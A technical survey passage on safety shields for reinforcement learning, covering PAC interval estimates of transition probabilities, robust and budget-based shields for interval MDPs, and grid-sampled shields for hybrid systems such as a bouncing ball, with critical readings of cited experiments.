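They also list the corrected Wilson interval as reaching the required confidence for every true probability, but it can fall short when δ_T is very small. For example, an event with a true probability of 0.0015% has about a 1.5% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 tries, and a single occurrence already raises the lower limit to 0.0019%. With δ_T at 0.0005, the interval therefore excludes the true probability thirty times as often as it should. This invalidates the stated confidence, but it does not understate the risk of a slip, because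 the error affects the lower limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the problem.

### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues propose a different kind of interval that adapts faster to new data. Each transition starts with a prior interval from a to b and a strength n, the number of imaginary tries on which the prior rests. After N real tries with k occurrences, the new limits are

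a′ = (n·a + k) / (n + N) and b′ = (n·b + k) / (n + N)

and the strength grows by N. The method keeps two values for the strength. It uses the larger one while the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the smaller one when they conflict, so that surprising data count for more.

Suilen and colleagues start from an interval of 0.01% to 99.99% with strengths of 5 and 10. For 10 slips in 1,000 tries, this gives a range of 0.99% to 1.98%, much narrower than Clopper-Pearson's. This range is too narrow for the data because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For a transition with a true probability of 50%, the interval after 1,000 tries is about one percentage point wide and contains that probability only about 22% of the time. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow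 without bound, but Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that they carry no PAC guarantee for any finite log.

Their advantage shows when the environment changes. Suppose the slip probability jumps to 8%, and the next 100 tries contain 8 slips. The upper limit rises only from 2.0% to 2.5%, because the 1,000 old tries still outweigh the new ones. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength. With caps of 50 and 100, the upper limit rises to 6.0% at once, and the shield would start blocking fast moves. They tested this by swapping an environment's transition probabilities partway through learning. Of the three methods compared, only the capped intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap. The test measured how well the policies performed, and performing well is a weaker requirement than never understating a danger.

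### Transitions that nobody has observed

Slow moves slip once in 10,000 tries, so a log of 1,000 slow moves contains no slip about 90% of the time. The point estimate is then zero, and slow moves never slip in the model. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the slip probability is 0.83%. More data would lower this limit but never bring it to zero, because a sufficiently rare event can be absent from any finite log.

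The remaining margin of error can make the shield block every action. If each slow move might slip with a probability of 0.83%, ten of them carry a worst-case risk of 8%, which exceeds the 5% limit. Without a horizon, this problem can remain however large the sample is. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that someone tosses until it lands heads. The probability that it ever does is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which is true.

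One remedy is to assume that the graph is known, as Suilen and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues do. The designer lists the possible transitions in advance and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the list omits a real transition, that transition has probability zero in every MDP in the interval model, so even the worst-case calculation leaves it out. The shield may then permit an action that leads directly to an accident, even if the intervals for all the listed transitions are correct. More data will not correct the model unless a program also checks the log for outcomes that the graph excludes.

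The other remedy is to assume that the designer knows a positive number, p_min, such that every transition is either impossible or has probability at least p_min. Such a number exists for every finite MDP, so the assumption is only that the designer knows one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) relies on this assumption because its agent must not take an action until it knows every state the action could lead to.

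To apply the assumption, the designer adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the next states observed after an action. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another transition, so the designer can rule out any others at the chosen confidence. The number of tries needed depends heavily on p_min. If every try led to the same next state and δ_T is 0.0005, Clopper-Pearson needs 826 tries for a p_min of 1% and nearly 83,000 for 0.01%. The permitted error also has to cover more transitions, because without a graph any state might follow any other.

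If p_min is too high, the procedure deletes real transitions. Suppose the designer assumes a p_min of 1%. The first 826 slow moves will probably contain no slip, in which case the model will have no transition from a slow move to the pit. But as long as the intervals are correct, the deleted transitions of an action have a combined probability of at most p_min. Over ten slow moves, the model could therefore omit a risk of up to about 10% if p_min is 1%, which is twice what the designer permits, but only up to about 0.1% if p_min is 0.01%.

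The easier assumption to defend depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues mention chemical reactions, for which bounds on the rates are usually available. For components whose error rates depend on unpredictable influences, an engineer may be able to list every failure but not say how rare each one could be.

### What the confidence level covers

The 95% describes the procedure of collecting data and computing intervals. If many teams each collected a new log from the same environment, we would expect at least 95% of the resulting models to contain the true MDP. In practice the share is usually higher, because the union bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval are both conservative.

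A deployed shield is built from a single log. If the model learned from that log does not contain the true probabilities, the guarantee sets no limit on how wrong the model can be. The confidence level is therefore not the share of runs that will be safe. The permitted error of 5% limits the chance of an unlucky log during data collection, while the 5% risk limit applies to slips during operation, and the two numbers match only by coincidence. If a company installs the same shield on 1,000 robots, an unlucky log affects all 1,000 rather than 5% of them.

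Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume that each try is an independent draw from the same distribution. In an MDP, this holds if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the tiles become slippery in the rain, but the state does not include the weather. A thousand tries on one dry afternoon amount to a single observation of the weather, so the calculated margin of error is far too small.

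Schnitzer and colleagues handle variation between environments by sampling whole environments, each with its own unknown transition probabilities. In most of their benchmarks, they set aside 300 environments to check a finished policy. This let them state with 99% confidence that the policy had at most a 2.7% chance of performing worse than guaranteed in a new environment. That bound depends mainly on the number of environments sampled, so running more trials in the same environments would not improve it.

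The environment must also remain as it was when the designer collected the data. Worn wheels or a new floor coating can change p, and the data already logged will not reflect the change. Suilen and colleagues left the Hoeffding intervals out of their tests with changing probabilities because the guarantee is not meaningful under those conditions.

To use a standard interval, the designer must fix the number of tries without looking at the results. Kueffner and colleagues prove that a standard interval recomputed after every new try can be certain to miss the true value at some point. A shield that keeps re-estimating from the agent's own data therefore needs intervals designed for repeated updating.

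## Computing a shield that is safe for every model the data allow

An interval MDP describes infinitely many possible environments, and the designer does not know which one is real. A robust shield permits an action only if the action's risk stays within the limit in the most dangerous environment that fits the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true risk cannot exceed this worst-case risk.

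*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes robust value iteration, the standard way to find this worst case, as a game. The agent picks an action, then an imaginary adversary, usually called nature, picks transition probabilities within the bounds. The next state is drawn at random from those probabilities. For a shield, the agent tries to keep the risk low while nature tries to raise it.

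### How nature chooses the probabilities

Value iteration works backwards from the bad states. With exact probabilities, each step averages the risk over the possible next states. The robust version takes the worst such average:

risk(s, a) = max Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′, h − 1)

The maximum covers all probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to one. The term r(s′, h − 1) is again the smallest risk the agent can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps, now under the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

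Nature's choice takes little computing. The program first gives every next state its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, raising each state to its upper limit in order of danger, most dangerous first, until none is left. Suppose a fast move can end in the pit (0.3% to 2.6%), on the pit's edge (5% to 15%) or safely on the next tile (85% to 94%), and that the risk from the edge is 18%. The lower limits add up to 90.3%, which leaves 9.7 points to distribute. Raising the pit to its upper limit uses 2.3 points, and the other 7.4 bring the edge to 12.4%. The worst-case risk is 0.026 + 0.124 × 0.18, or 4.8%, and the shield permits the move. Using both upper limits would give 5.3% and block the move, although no environment in the model has both probabilities that high.

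Now suppose that the last two of the robot's ten tiles slope downhill, so a robot that moves fast on the ninth tile cannot slow down on the tenth. The log still contains 10 slips in 1,000 fast moves. With the point estimate of 1%, moving fast carries a risk of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and a shield built from that estimate permits it. The upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.61%. The worst case uses this value on both tiles, which gives a risk of 0.0261 + 0.9739 × 0.0261, or about 5.2%, so the robust shield blocks the move. The robust shield permitted a single fast move with the same interval, but the margin of error adds to the worst-case risk on every further tile.

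Nature chooses separately for each state and action. Suilen and colleagues call such a model rectangular. This independence lets the program solve one small problem at a time, but it can also make the shield too strict. For example, a side wind might push the robot towards the pit on one tile and away from it on another. The real wind has the same strength on both tiles, but nature can make it strong on the first and weak on the second. The computed risk is then higher than any real wind could cause. Modelling the link between the tiles would remove the excess, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

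Nature can also change its choice each time the robot returns to a tile. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let this choice depend on the whole history of the run. A shield that is safe against such an adversary stays safe if the slip probability drifts during operation, as long as it stays within the interval.

Without a finite horizon, the computation also needs a stopping rule. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches the risk from below, so stopping early understates the risk. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead keeps a lower and an upper value for every state and updates both against nature's choice of transition probabilities. A shield should use the value that overstates the risk.

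### A robust shield from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from an existing log and cannot act in the environment before deployment. Galesloot and colleagues build a robust shield for this setting. The agent must reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. The designer supplies the transition graph and the target and unsafe states. The shield permits an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still keep the probability of failure from that point on below a threshold θ. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the safest action and any others that are almost as safe.

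Galesloot and colleagues combine this shield with safe policy improvement. In that field, "safe" means that the new policy should, with high probability, earn at least about as much reward as the baseline policy that produced the log. One common algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is low, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action, even if the action is dangerous. Elsewhere, it maximises reward in a model built from point estimates.

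The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the permitted ones. It then improves the policy without restoring any blocked action. The interval model determines which actions are available, and the point estimates determine which of them look most rewarding. An error in the point estimates can therefore reduce the reward but cannot unblock an action.

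Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times and using intervals with 90% confidence. In Wet Chicken, which has 26 states, a boat receives more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall. Frozen Lake is a slippery grid of 64 tiles with holes. Random MDPs are randomly generated models with 50 states, five of them traps. The fourth task is a Pac-Man maze with two randomly moving ghosts and 117,649 states. The threshold θ was 1% in the Pac-Man maze and 20% in the other three tasks.

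The shielded methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones when the logs were small, and performed about equally well when the logs were large. The shield helped most in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the size of the log. In Frozen Lake, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal when the logs were small, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones fell into them.

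The choice of baselines favoured the shield. The baselines acted at random half the time in three of the tasks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken, so they took many dangerous actions that a shield could prevent. A shield would have less to correct in a careful operator's behaviour. The operator's log would also contain few tries of risky actions, so the intervals for those actions would stay wide and the shield would probably block them.

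Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by reward. Unsafe states carried a negative reward, so a policy with a negative average reward must sometimes enter them. But a policy with a positive average may enter them too, especially in Wet Chicken, where the boat earns the most at the edge of the waterfall. The results are therefore more direct evidence that shielding improved performance than of how often accidents happened.

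In some tasks, the shielded baseline performed worse as the log grew. More data narrowed the intervals and lowered the worst-case risks, so riskier actions passed the fixed threshold θ. Galesloot and colleagues had picked thresholds that worked well with small logs, but it is safer to set θ to the risk that would be acceptable if the probabilities were known.

### Risk from each state and risk over the whole run

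Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, every permitted action leaves the agent a way to keep its future risk within θ. Like the shield by Brorholt and colleagues, theirs ignores risks the agent has already taken, so θ does not limit the risk of the whole run.

On ten level tiles, for example, a robust shield with a 5% threshold permits every fast move. If the true slip probability is 1%, a robot that always moves fast falls in 9.6% of crossings, even though the intervals contain that value.

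Heck and colleagues give an example with an exact model and a permitted risk of 20%. An agent passes through three states in turn. In each of the first two, it can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of disaster. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. Choosing the risky action once brings the total risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so a shield that applies the limit in each state permits that action in both of the first two states. An agent that takes it both times has a 27.1% risk of disaster.

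Heck and colleagues limit the risk of the whole run by building a shield from a log of choices, each stored with the history that led to it. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. Their program then adds the logged choices one at a time, and after each it computes the highest risk of any policy the enlarged shield would permit. It keeps the addition only if that risk stays within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can raise the risk enough that a later, more useful one would exceed the limit.

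The program can also extend the shield during operation, but only between runs. If it extended the shield during a run, it could allow a risk in the branch that occurred without counting the risks it would have allowed in the other branches.

The table shows four of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit that Heck and colleagues tested, all with exact models. The per-state shield blocks actions whose risk is too far above that of the safest action. "Greedy" agents pursue reward and ignore safety, and "random" agents choose each available action with equal probability.

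| Task and agent | Permitted risk | Risk without shield | Risk with per-state shield | Risk with log-built shield | Actions permitted, per-state shield | Actions permitted, log-built shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 5.0% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Drone delivery, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, random | 1% | 96.2% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 83.9% | 72.2% |
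| Larger drone task, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 91.5% | 74.3% |

In the power management task, where a device must serve requests before its battery runs out, the per-state shield never intervened. In the larger drone task, it kept the risk within the limit and permitted more actions than the log-built shield. A per-state shield can therefore work well for a particular agent, but its construction does not guarantee that the risk over a whole run stays within the limit.

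The log-built shield needs exact probabilities. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) handles intervals by fixing a set of permitted actions for each state. Its program searches for sets that permit as many actions as possible while ensuring that any policy that stays within them meets the whole-run requirement for every model in the intervals. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) proved that finding the most permissive sets is NP-hard.

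Fixed sets also waste some of the permitted risk. If the whole crossing is allowed a risk of at most 5% and p could be as high as 2.61%, only one of the ten tiles can permit a fast move. The designer has to pick that tile in advance, because the sets cannot depend on whether the robot has already moved fast elsewhere.

### Carrying a budget through the run

The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remembers how much risk remains. At the start of a run, it holds a violation budget equal to p_max, the permitted probability of breaking the safety property during the whole run. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and divides the budget by naming a new one for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if

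Σ ρ(a) · max Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(a, s′) ≤ y

Here ρ(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, v(a, s′) is its budget if that action leads to s′, and y is its current budget. The maximum is again taken over all transition probabilities within the intervals, so the expected next budget must not exceed the current one even in the worst case.

Each new budget must also be at least the smallest worst-case risk that the agent can achieve from that state. This prevents the agent from choosing a budget too low to meet. After a violation, the budget is 1.

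Suppose the robot may fall in at most 5% of crossings of the ten level tiles. If it moves fast on the first tile, it may fall with a probability of 2.61%. The rule then requires 0.0261 × 1 + 0.9739 × v ≤ 0.05, so the robot's remaining budget v is at most 2.45%. A second fast move would need 2.69%, including the slow moves after it, so the shield rejects it. But the robot may choose at random, moving fast on the second tile with a probability of 91%. If it does move fast, its remaining budget covers only slow moves. If it moves slowly on the first tile instead, it keeps a budget of 4.99%, which it can use on any later tile.

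The rule limits the risk of the whole run because the budget's average over all possible runs never rises. This average starts at p_max, so it stays at or below p_max. Every run that has broken the property has a budget of 1, so the probability of breaking the property is also at most p_max.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows this rule keeps the true probability of a violation at or below p_max, both during and after training. The theorem requires that the safety abstraction is finite, that the learned intervals contain its true transition probabilities, and that the smallest worst-case risk from the initial state is at most p_max. If that risk were higher, no policy could guarantee the bound for every model the intervals allow.

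The theorem holds with the same confidence as the intervals. If a designer builds the shield from a log whose intervals have 95% confidence and performs one run with p_max at 5%, the total probability of a violation is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. The 5% limit applies to each run separately, so an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may break the property in about 500 of them without contradicting the theorem.

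Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the smallest worst-case risks are exact and the abstraction loses nothing, every policy that is safe throughout the robust model can pass the shield. This does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can always permit every safe policy and block every unsafe one, because that proof depends on the shield having no information about the agent's plans for the branch that chance did not select.

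Under the budget rule, the agent supplies this information by dividing its budget in advance. In the five-state example, where chance leads to one of two states and the total budget is 50%, the agent can assign 100% to one state and nothing to the other, or 50% to each. It can then take the disastrous action only where it has assigned enough budget. The two results are therefore compatible, but an ordinary agent, which proposes only actions, needs an extra component to divide the budget before it can use this shield.

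### How much reward the shield can cost

A robust shield blocks some policies that are safe in the real environment, because it must also protect the agent in environments that do not exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the reward that this can cost. Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B. The best policy under the shield then earns at most this much less than the best safe policy in the real environment:

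2B · ( ε_β + ηH / (κ + ηH) )

The term ε_β covers numerical error in the computed risks and is zero if they are exact. The number η is the largest total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the true next-state distribution and any distribution in the learned model. H bounds the expected number of steps until the run either violates the property or can no longer do so. The slack κ is how far the safest policy's worst-case risk lies below p_max.

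More data reduce η, which shrinks the second term. A larger slack also shrinks it, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct a permissible policy by mixing the best real policy with a very cautious one, and the more slack the cautious policy has, the less of it the mixture needs.

This bound requires a finite environment and a learned model in which every choice by nature has the same transition graph. The smallest worst-case risk must be strictly below p_max, and the sequence of abstract states and actions must determine the full history of the environment. A second version of the theorem covers discounted rewards. It drops the fixed-graph requirement and adds a term for replacing the best policy with a cautious one after a certain number of steps.

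The requirement about histories holds in Pac-Man because his path shows which coins he has collected, even though the abstraction leaves the coins out. It fails in one of the data-streaming tasks that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use as tests, where the shield tracks only a danger level and the time. Neither determines how full the randomly emptying buffer is, so the near-optimality theorem does not cover that task, although the soundness theorem does.

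The bound can also be very loose. For the ten level tiles with a true slip probability of 1%, η is 1.61 percentage points, H is 10 and κ is 4.9%. The fraction ηH / (κ + ηH) is then 77%, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 77% of the largest possible difference in reward. Reducing this bound to 10% would take about 400,000 fast moves. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the loss disappears as data accumulate, not for planning how many samples to collect.

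### Tests against shields built from point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in three environments, each in two variants. One shield used the exact probabilities and another used point estimates. The other two were robust shields with 95% confidence, one given the transition graph and one that learned it using a known minimum probability. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state.

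In the streaming environment, an agent fills a data buffer and must not use a fast connection too often. In the variant, it must not let a danger level rise too high. In the grid world, which has 225 slippery tiles, the agent must avoid bombs. In its variant, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for the next step. The third environment is Pac-Man with one ghost, and in the variant Pac-Man sometimes slips.

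The robust shields met the required level of safety wherever the program could build them, whereas shields built from point estimates often missed it unless they were based on many samples. With few samples, the robust shields were safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of the shield built from exact probabilities.

For slippery Pac-Man, the program could not build a robust shield from the smallest samples, because the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the permitted risk in the worst case. The shield that learned the graph needed a minimum number of samples in every environment before it could rule out unseen transitions. A designer with too little data has to collect more or accept a higher p_max. A shield built from point estimates would be available immediately, but it would have no guarantee.

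The tests provide less evidence about strict safety requirements. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in half of all runs. Only ordinary Pac-Man (5%) and the medic task (1%) had limits closer to what a safety engineer might set. In the first streaming task, the limit was on how often the agent used the fast connection, which involves no chance, so point estimates could hardly be wrong.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and used 15 episodes for each evaluation. Fifteen episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 18%. Pooling the three seeds gives 45 episodes and lowers this bound to 6.4%, which is still above the limits in Pac-Man and the medic task. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 episodes without a violation. The tests can reveal a shield that fails badly, as some of those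 built from point estimates did, but the evidence that the robust shields meet strict limits comes from the theorem.

The tested program is also stricter than the theory requires. To avoid searching through every way of dividing the budget, it gives each next state the minimum that state needs plus the same extra amount. In the five-state example by Heck and colleagues, this gives both states a budget of 50%. The agent can then take the disastrous action in either state with probability at most one half, but it cannot reserve the whole budget for one of them. Some of the reward lost in the tests may come from this shortcut rather than from uncertainty about the probabilities.

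The method needs a lot of data, which limits where it can be used. Pac-Man's safety abstraction has 4,624 states, so sampling a single action 20,000 times in every state takes more than 92 million samples. The program must also be able to place Pac-Man and the ghost in each position, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical system.

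## Sampling a simulator to shield continuous and hybrid systems

The shields described so far need a finite list of states, which many physical systems lack because quantities such as height, speed or voltage vary continuously. A designer can start a simulator of such a system from any chosen state, but cannot run it from every state because there are infinitely many.

### A ball that must keep bouncing

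A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, from a group at Aalborg University, uses the example of a ball that an agent must keep bouncing. The state is the ball's height and velocity, which gravity changes smoothly while the ball is in the air. When the ball hits the ground, it reverses direction at once and keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each hit carries a penalty of 1. The ball is dead once it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less, and the safety property is that this never happens.

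The group calls this a hybrid MDP, because the next state comes from running a hybrid system until the agent's next decision. An agent trained without a shield and penalized 1,000 for letting the ball die learned to hit the ball about 48 times in 120 seconds, but its strategy was still unsafe.

An exact shield requires knowing which states the ball can reach within 0.1 seconds. An algorithm can always determine this for the ball because the question involves only polynomials, but the computing time can grow doubly exponentially. If the equations of motion contain sines or cosines, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Over longer periods, reachability is undecidable even for much simpler systems. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proves this for finite-state machines with clocks if the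 machine can pause even one clock.

Some programs compute a set that is certain to contain every reachable state, rather than the exact set. The resulting shield is safe, but the set is larger than necessary, and keeping it small requires many short time steps. The 41-hour computation for the ball used steps of a thousandth of a second. With steps twice as long, the program ran for over 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe.

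### From simulations to a shield

The Aalborg group's alternative is the "barbaric method", a name it credits to the computer scientist Oded Maler. The designer divides the range of heights and velocities into a grid of small rectangular cells. The program then places evenly spaced points in each cell. The group's illustration uses four per dimension, or 16 per cell. From each point, the program simulates the ball for 0.1 seconds under each action and records the cell where it ends up. If at least one simulation leads from one cell to another, the program adds that transition to a graph.

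When the outcome is random, the program can treat the random quantity as another dimension and simulate evenly spaced values of it. If the designer knows which value is the most dangerous, simulating only that one is enough. For the ball, the most dangerous value is the one that makes it lose the most speed when it bounces.

The program then solves the same worst-case game as for the water tank, with cells in place of states. During operation, the shield looks up the current cell and permits the actions that lead only to cells in the winning region. The shield permits both actions in most of the ball's safe region and forces a hit only in a small area.

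The group proves that this shield is safe if the graph contains every real transition between cells. The grid makes the shield more cautious, because an action that is dangerous from one part of a cell counts as dangerous everywhere in it. Sampling can make the shield less cautious. Every recorded transition is real, but the graph may lack others, so the shield may allow a dangerous action.

### Gaps between the sample points

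Suppose the robot beside the pit now moves along a continuous strip of floor, which the designer divides into cells 10 centimetres long. One cell contains an icy patch between 4 and 6 centimetres from its edge, and a fast move that starts on the patch always ends in the pit. The program tests four points per cell, so it simulates fast moves from 0, 3.3, 6.7 and just under 10 centimetres. All four moves avoid the pit, so the shield permits fast moves from anywhere in the cell. A robot that moves fast from a random position in the cell then has a 20% chance of falling.

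Seven points would be 1.7 centimetres apart, so at least one would land on any patch 2 centimetres wide. But the designer has to know the width of the narrowest hazard to choose the number of points.

Gaps can also arise without a hidden hazard if an action moves nearby states further apart. Suppose two states a distance d apart always end up at most L·d apart. With cells of width γ and n points per dimension, neighbouring points are γ/(n − 1) apart, so their end points are at most Lγ/(n − 1) apart. In one dimension, the program can skip a cell between two end points only if this distance exceeds γ, which requires n − 1 < L. The cell width cancels out, so the remedy is to sample more points rather than shrink the cells. In several dimensions, the program can also miss a cell if the true set of end points overlaps only a corner of it.

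The group's measurements fit this calculation. It drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated a random action from each and checked whether the graph contained the resulting transition. With cells of width 1 or less and three points per dimension, the graph contained more than 99% of these transitions. Adding points raised this percentage more than shrinking the cells did.

Even 99% would leave about 12 unrecorded transitions in a 120-second run of 1,200 decisions. Most would be harmless, because they would lead to cells from which the agent can still keep the ball alive. The conservative grid also offsets some of the gaps, because another transition from the same cell often rules out the dangerous action.

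### Closing the gaps with a known limit on the dynamics

The number L in the calculation above is a Lipschitz constant. A designer who knows it can account for the states between the sample points. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems with random disturbances. Its program draws a region around each observed end point, large enough to contain the end points of all other states in the same cell under the same disturbance. It then counts how many of these regions lie entirely inside a target cell and how many at least touch it. Clopper-Pearson intervals turn the first count into a lower limit on the transition probability and the second into an upper limit.

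The result is an interval MDP with a PAC guarantee that also covers the states between the samples. Nazeri and colleagues use it to compute policies, but a designer could also compute a robust shield from it. In their example, a simulated car has to reach a parking area without hitting obstacles. Building a model with only 144 states, at 95% confidence, took 200 million samples and 72 minutes of computing. The guarantee was useless until they divided each cell into four or nine smaller ones, because the regions around the end points were too large.

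The bouncing ball's dynamics have no Lipschitz constant, because two balls that start very close together can be moving in opposite directions at the next decision if one has just bounced and the other is about to. For systems with such jumps, the Aalborg group relies on dense sampling and then tests the finished shield.

### What a finer grid costs

If each of a system's k dimensions is divided into c cells, and each cell is sampled at n points per dimension, every action needs (c·n)^k simulations. If c is 100 and n is 4, this is 160,000 simulations in two dimensions, 64 million in three and about 26 billion in four. Each random quantity that the program samples systematically adds a dimension. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes the same trade-off for gridded models in general, where grid error shrinks in proportion to the cell width but computation grows exponentially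 with the number of dimensions.

If several agents share an environment, the designer can sometimes split the problem by computing a separate shield for each agent, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) does. Each shield relies on assumptions about the other agents, and those agents' shields guarantee that the assumptions hold. The designer has to supply these guarantees.

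For the ball, the Aalborg group varied the cell width and the number of points. It tested each shield in a million runs with an agent that acted at random.

| Cell width | Points per dimension | Computing time | Violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | At least one |
| 0.02 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | None |
| 0.02 | 16 | 11 min 3 s | None |
| 0.01 | 2 | 16 min 49 s | None |
| 0.01 | 4 | 19 min | None |
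| 0.01 | 16 | 56 min 32 s | None |

The setting that was fastest to compute produced an unsafe shield. Doubling its number of points removed the observed violations and added 24 seconds of computing time. Halving the cell width instead also removed them, but the computation took nine times as long.

The group also built shields for three larger systems: a car that must follow another closely without hitting it, an industrial converter that must keep its output within half a volt of 15 volts, and an industrial oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption varies. With four points per dimension and the finest grids, computing the shields took 36 minutes for the car (1.5 million cells), 79 minutes for the converter (7 million) and over five hours for the pump (1.1 million). The pump took longest because it has the most dimensions. The tests showed no violations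 in any of the three systems.

One result for the converter shows why passing a test is weaker evidence than a proof. On the coarsest grid, the program found a shield with two points per dimension but none with three or four. The additional points revealed real transitions that made the starting state unsafe in the game, so even a complete graph on that grid would have no safe strategy. The first shield existed only because its graph lacked those transitions, yet it passed its test without a violation. A designer can check for this problem by recomputing the shield with more points, and can refine the grid if the program no longer finds one. On the two finer grids, the program found a shield with every number of points tried.

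### Shielding during training or only afterwards

The group also compared agents that trained under the shield with agents that received it only after training. It calls these two approaches pre-shielding and post-shielding, but elsewhere the terms usually describe whether a shield acts before or after the agent makes each choice.

Agents that trained under the shield performed better than agents that received it only after training. In the car-following task, where a lower cost means following more closely, training under the shield gave an average cost of 6,912. Adding the shield after training gave a cost of 11,371 when the shield picked replacement actions at random from the safe ones. Choosing replacements to minimise cost reduced this only to 10,768, and the average number of interventions rose from 13.5 to 17.4. An agent that trains without the shield may learn a strategy that depends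 on unsafe actions, and correcting individual actions later does not give it a good safe strategy.

The group tested unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety, so they could not replace a shield. Agents with low penalties achieved the lowest costs by violating the safety property.

### Testing the finished shield

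The million-run tests are an example of statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system meets a property by running many random simulations. Suppose each run violates the safety property with an unknown probability q, independently of the others. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

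q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1 run in 10,000 violates the property takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, or 5.3 if the designer uses a two-sided interval.

Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that no participant in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. It recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked, and both questions also apply to shields.

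*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* reports, with 99% confidence, that at least 99.9999% of runs are safe for the ball. At that confidence level, a million runs without a safety violation support a lower bound of only about 99.9995%, which is the figure the paper gives for the other systems.

As with the intervals for transition probabilities, the designer must fix the number of runs in advance. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) examines the methods that common tools use by default. UPPAAL, the tool the Aalborg group used, computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, which is sound for a fixed number of runs. But if the user asks for an interval of a certain width, UPPAAL checks after every run whether it can stop, which makes the stated confidence too high.

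Testing one shield after another until one passes has a similar effect. Suppose a designer tries 20 shields that each fail in exactly 1 run in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a violation, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted error of 5% among the 20 tests corrects for this and raises the requirement to about 60,000 runs without a violation per shield.

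The bound also depends on the length of a run. A run of the ball lasts 120 seconds, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs would mean about 26 failures in a year of continuous play if the risk stayed constant. Short runs from similar starting states may also never reach the conditions that arise after hours of operation.

The group used a random agent because a trained one might have learned to avoid danger and would rarely attempt the unsafe actions that test the shield. But if the shield fails only after one particular sequence of 20 actions, an agent choosing at random between two actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing that sequence on any one attempt. A reward-seeking agent might learn the sequence and repeat it in every run. The designer should therefore also test the shield with the trained agent, and ideally with one rewarded for causing violations.

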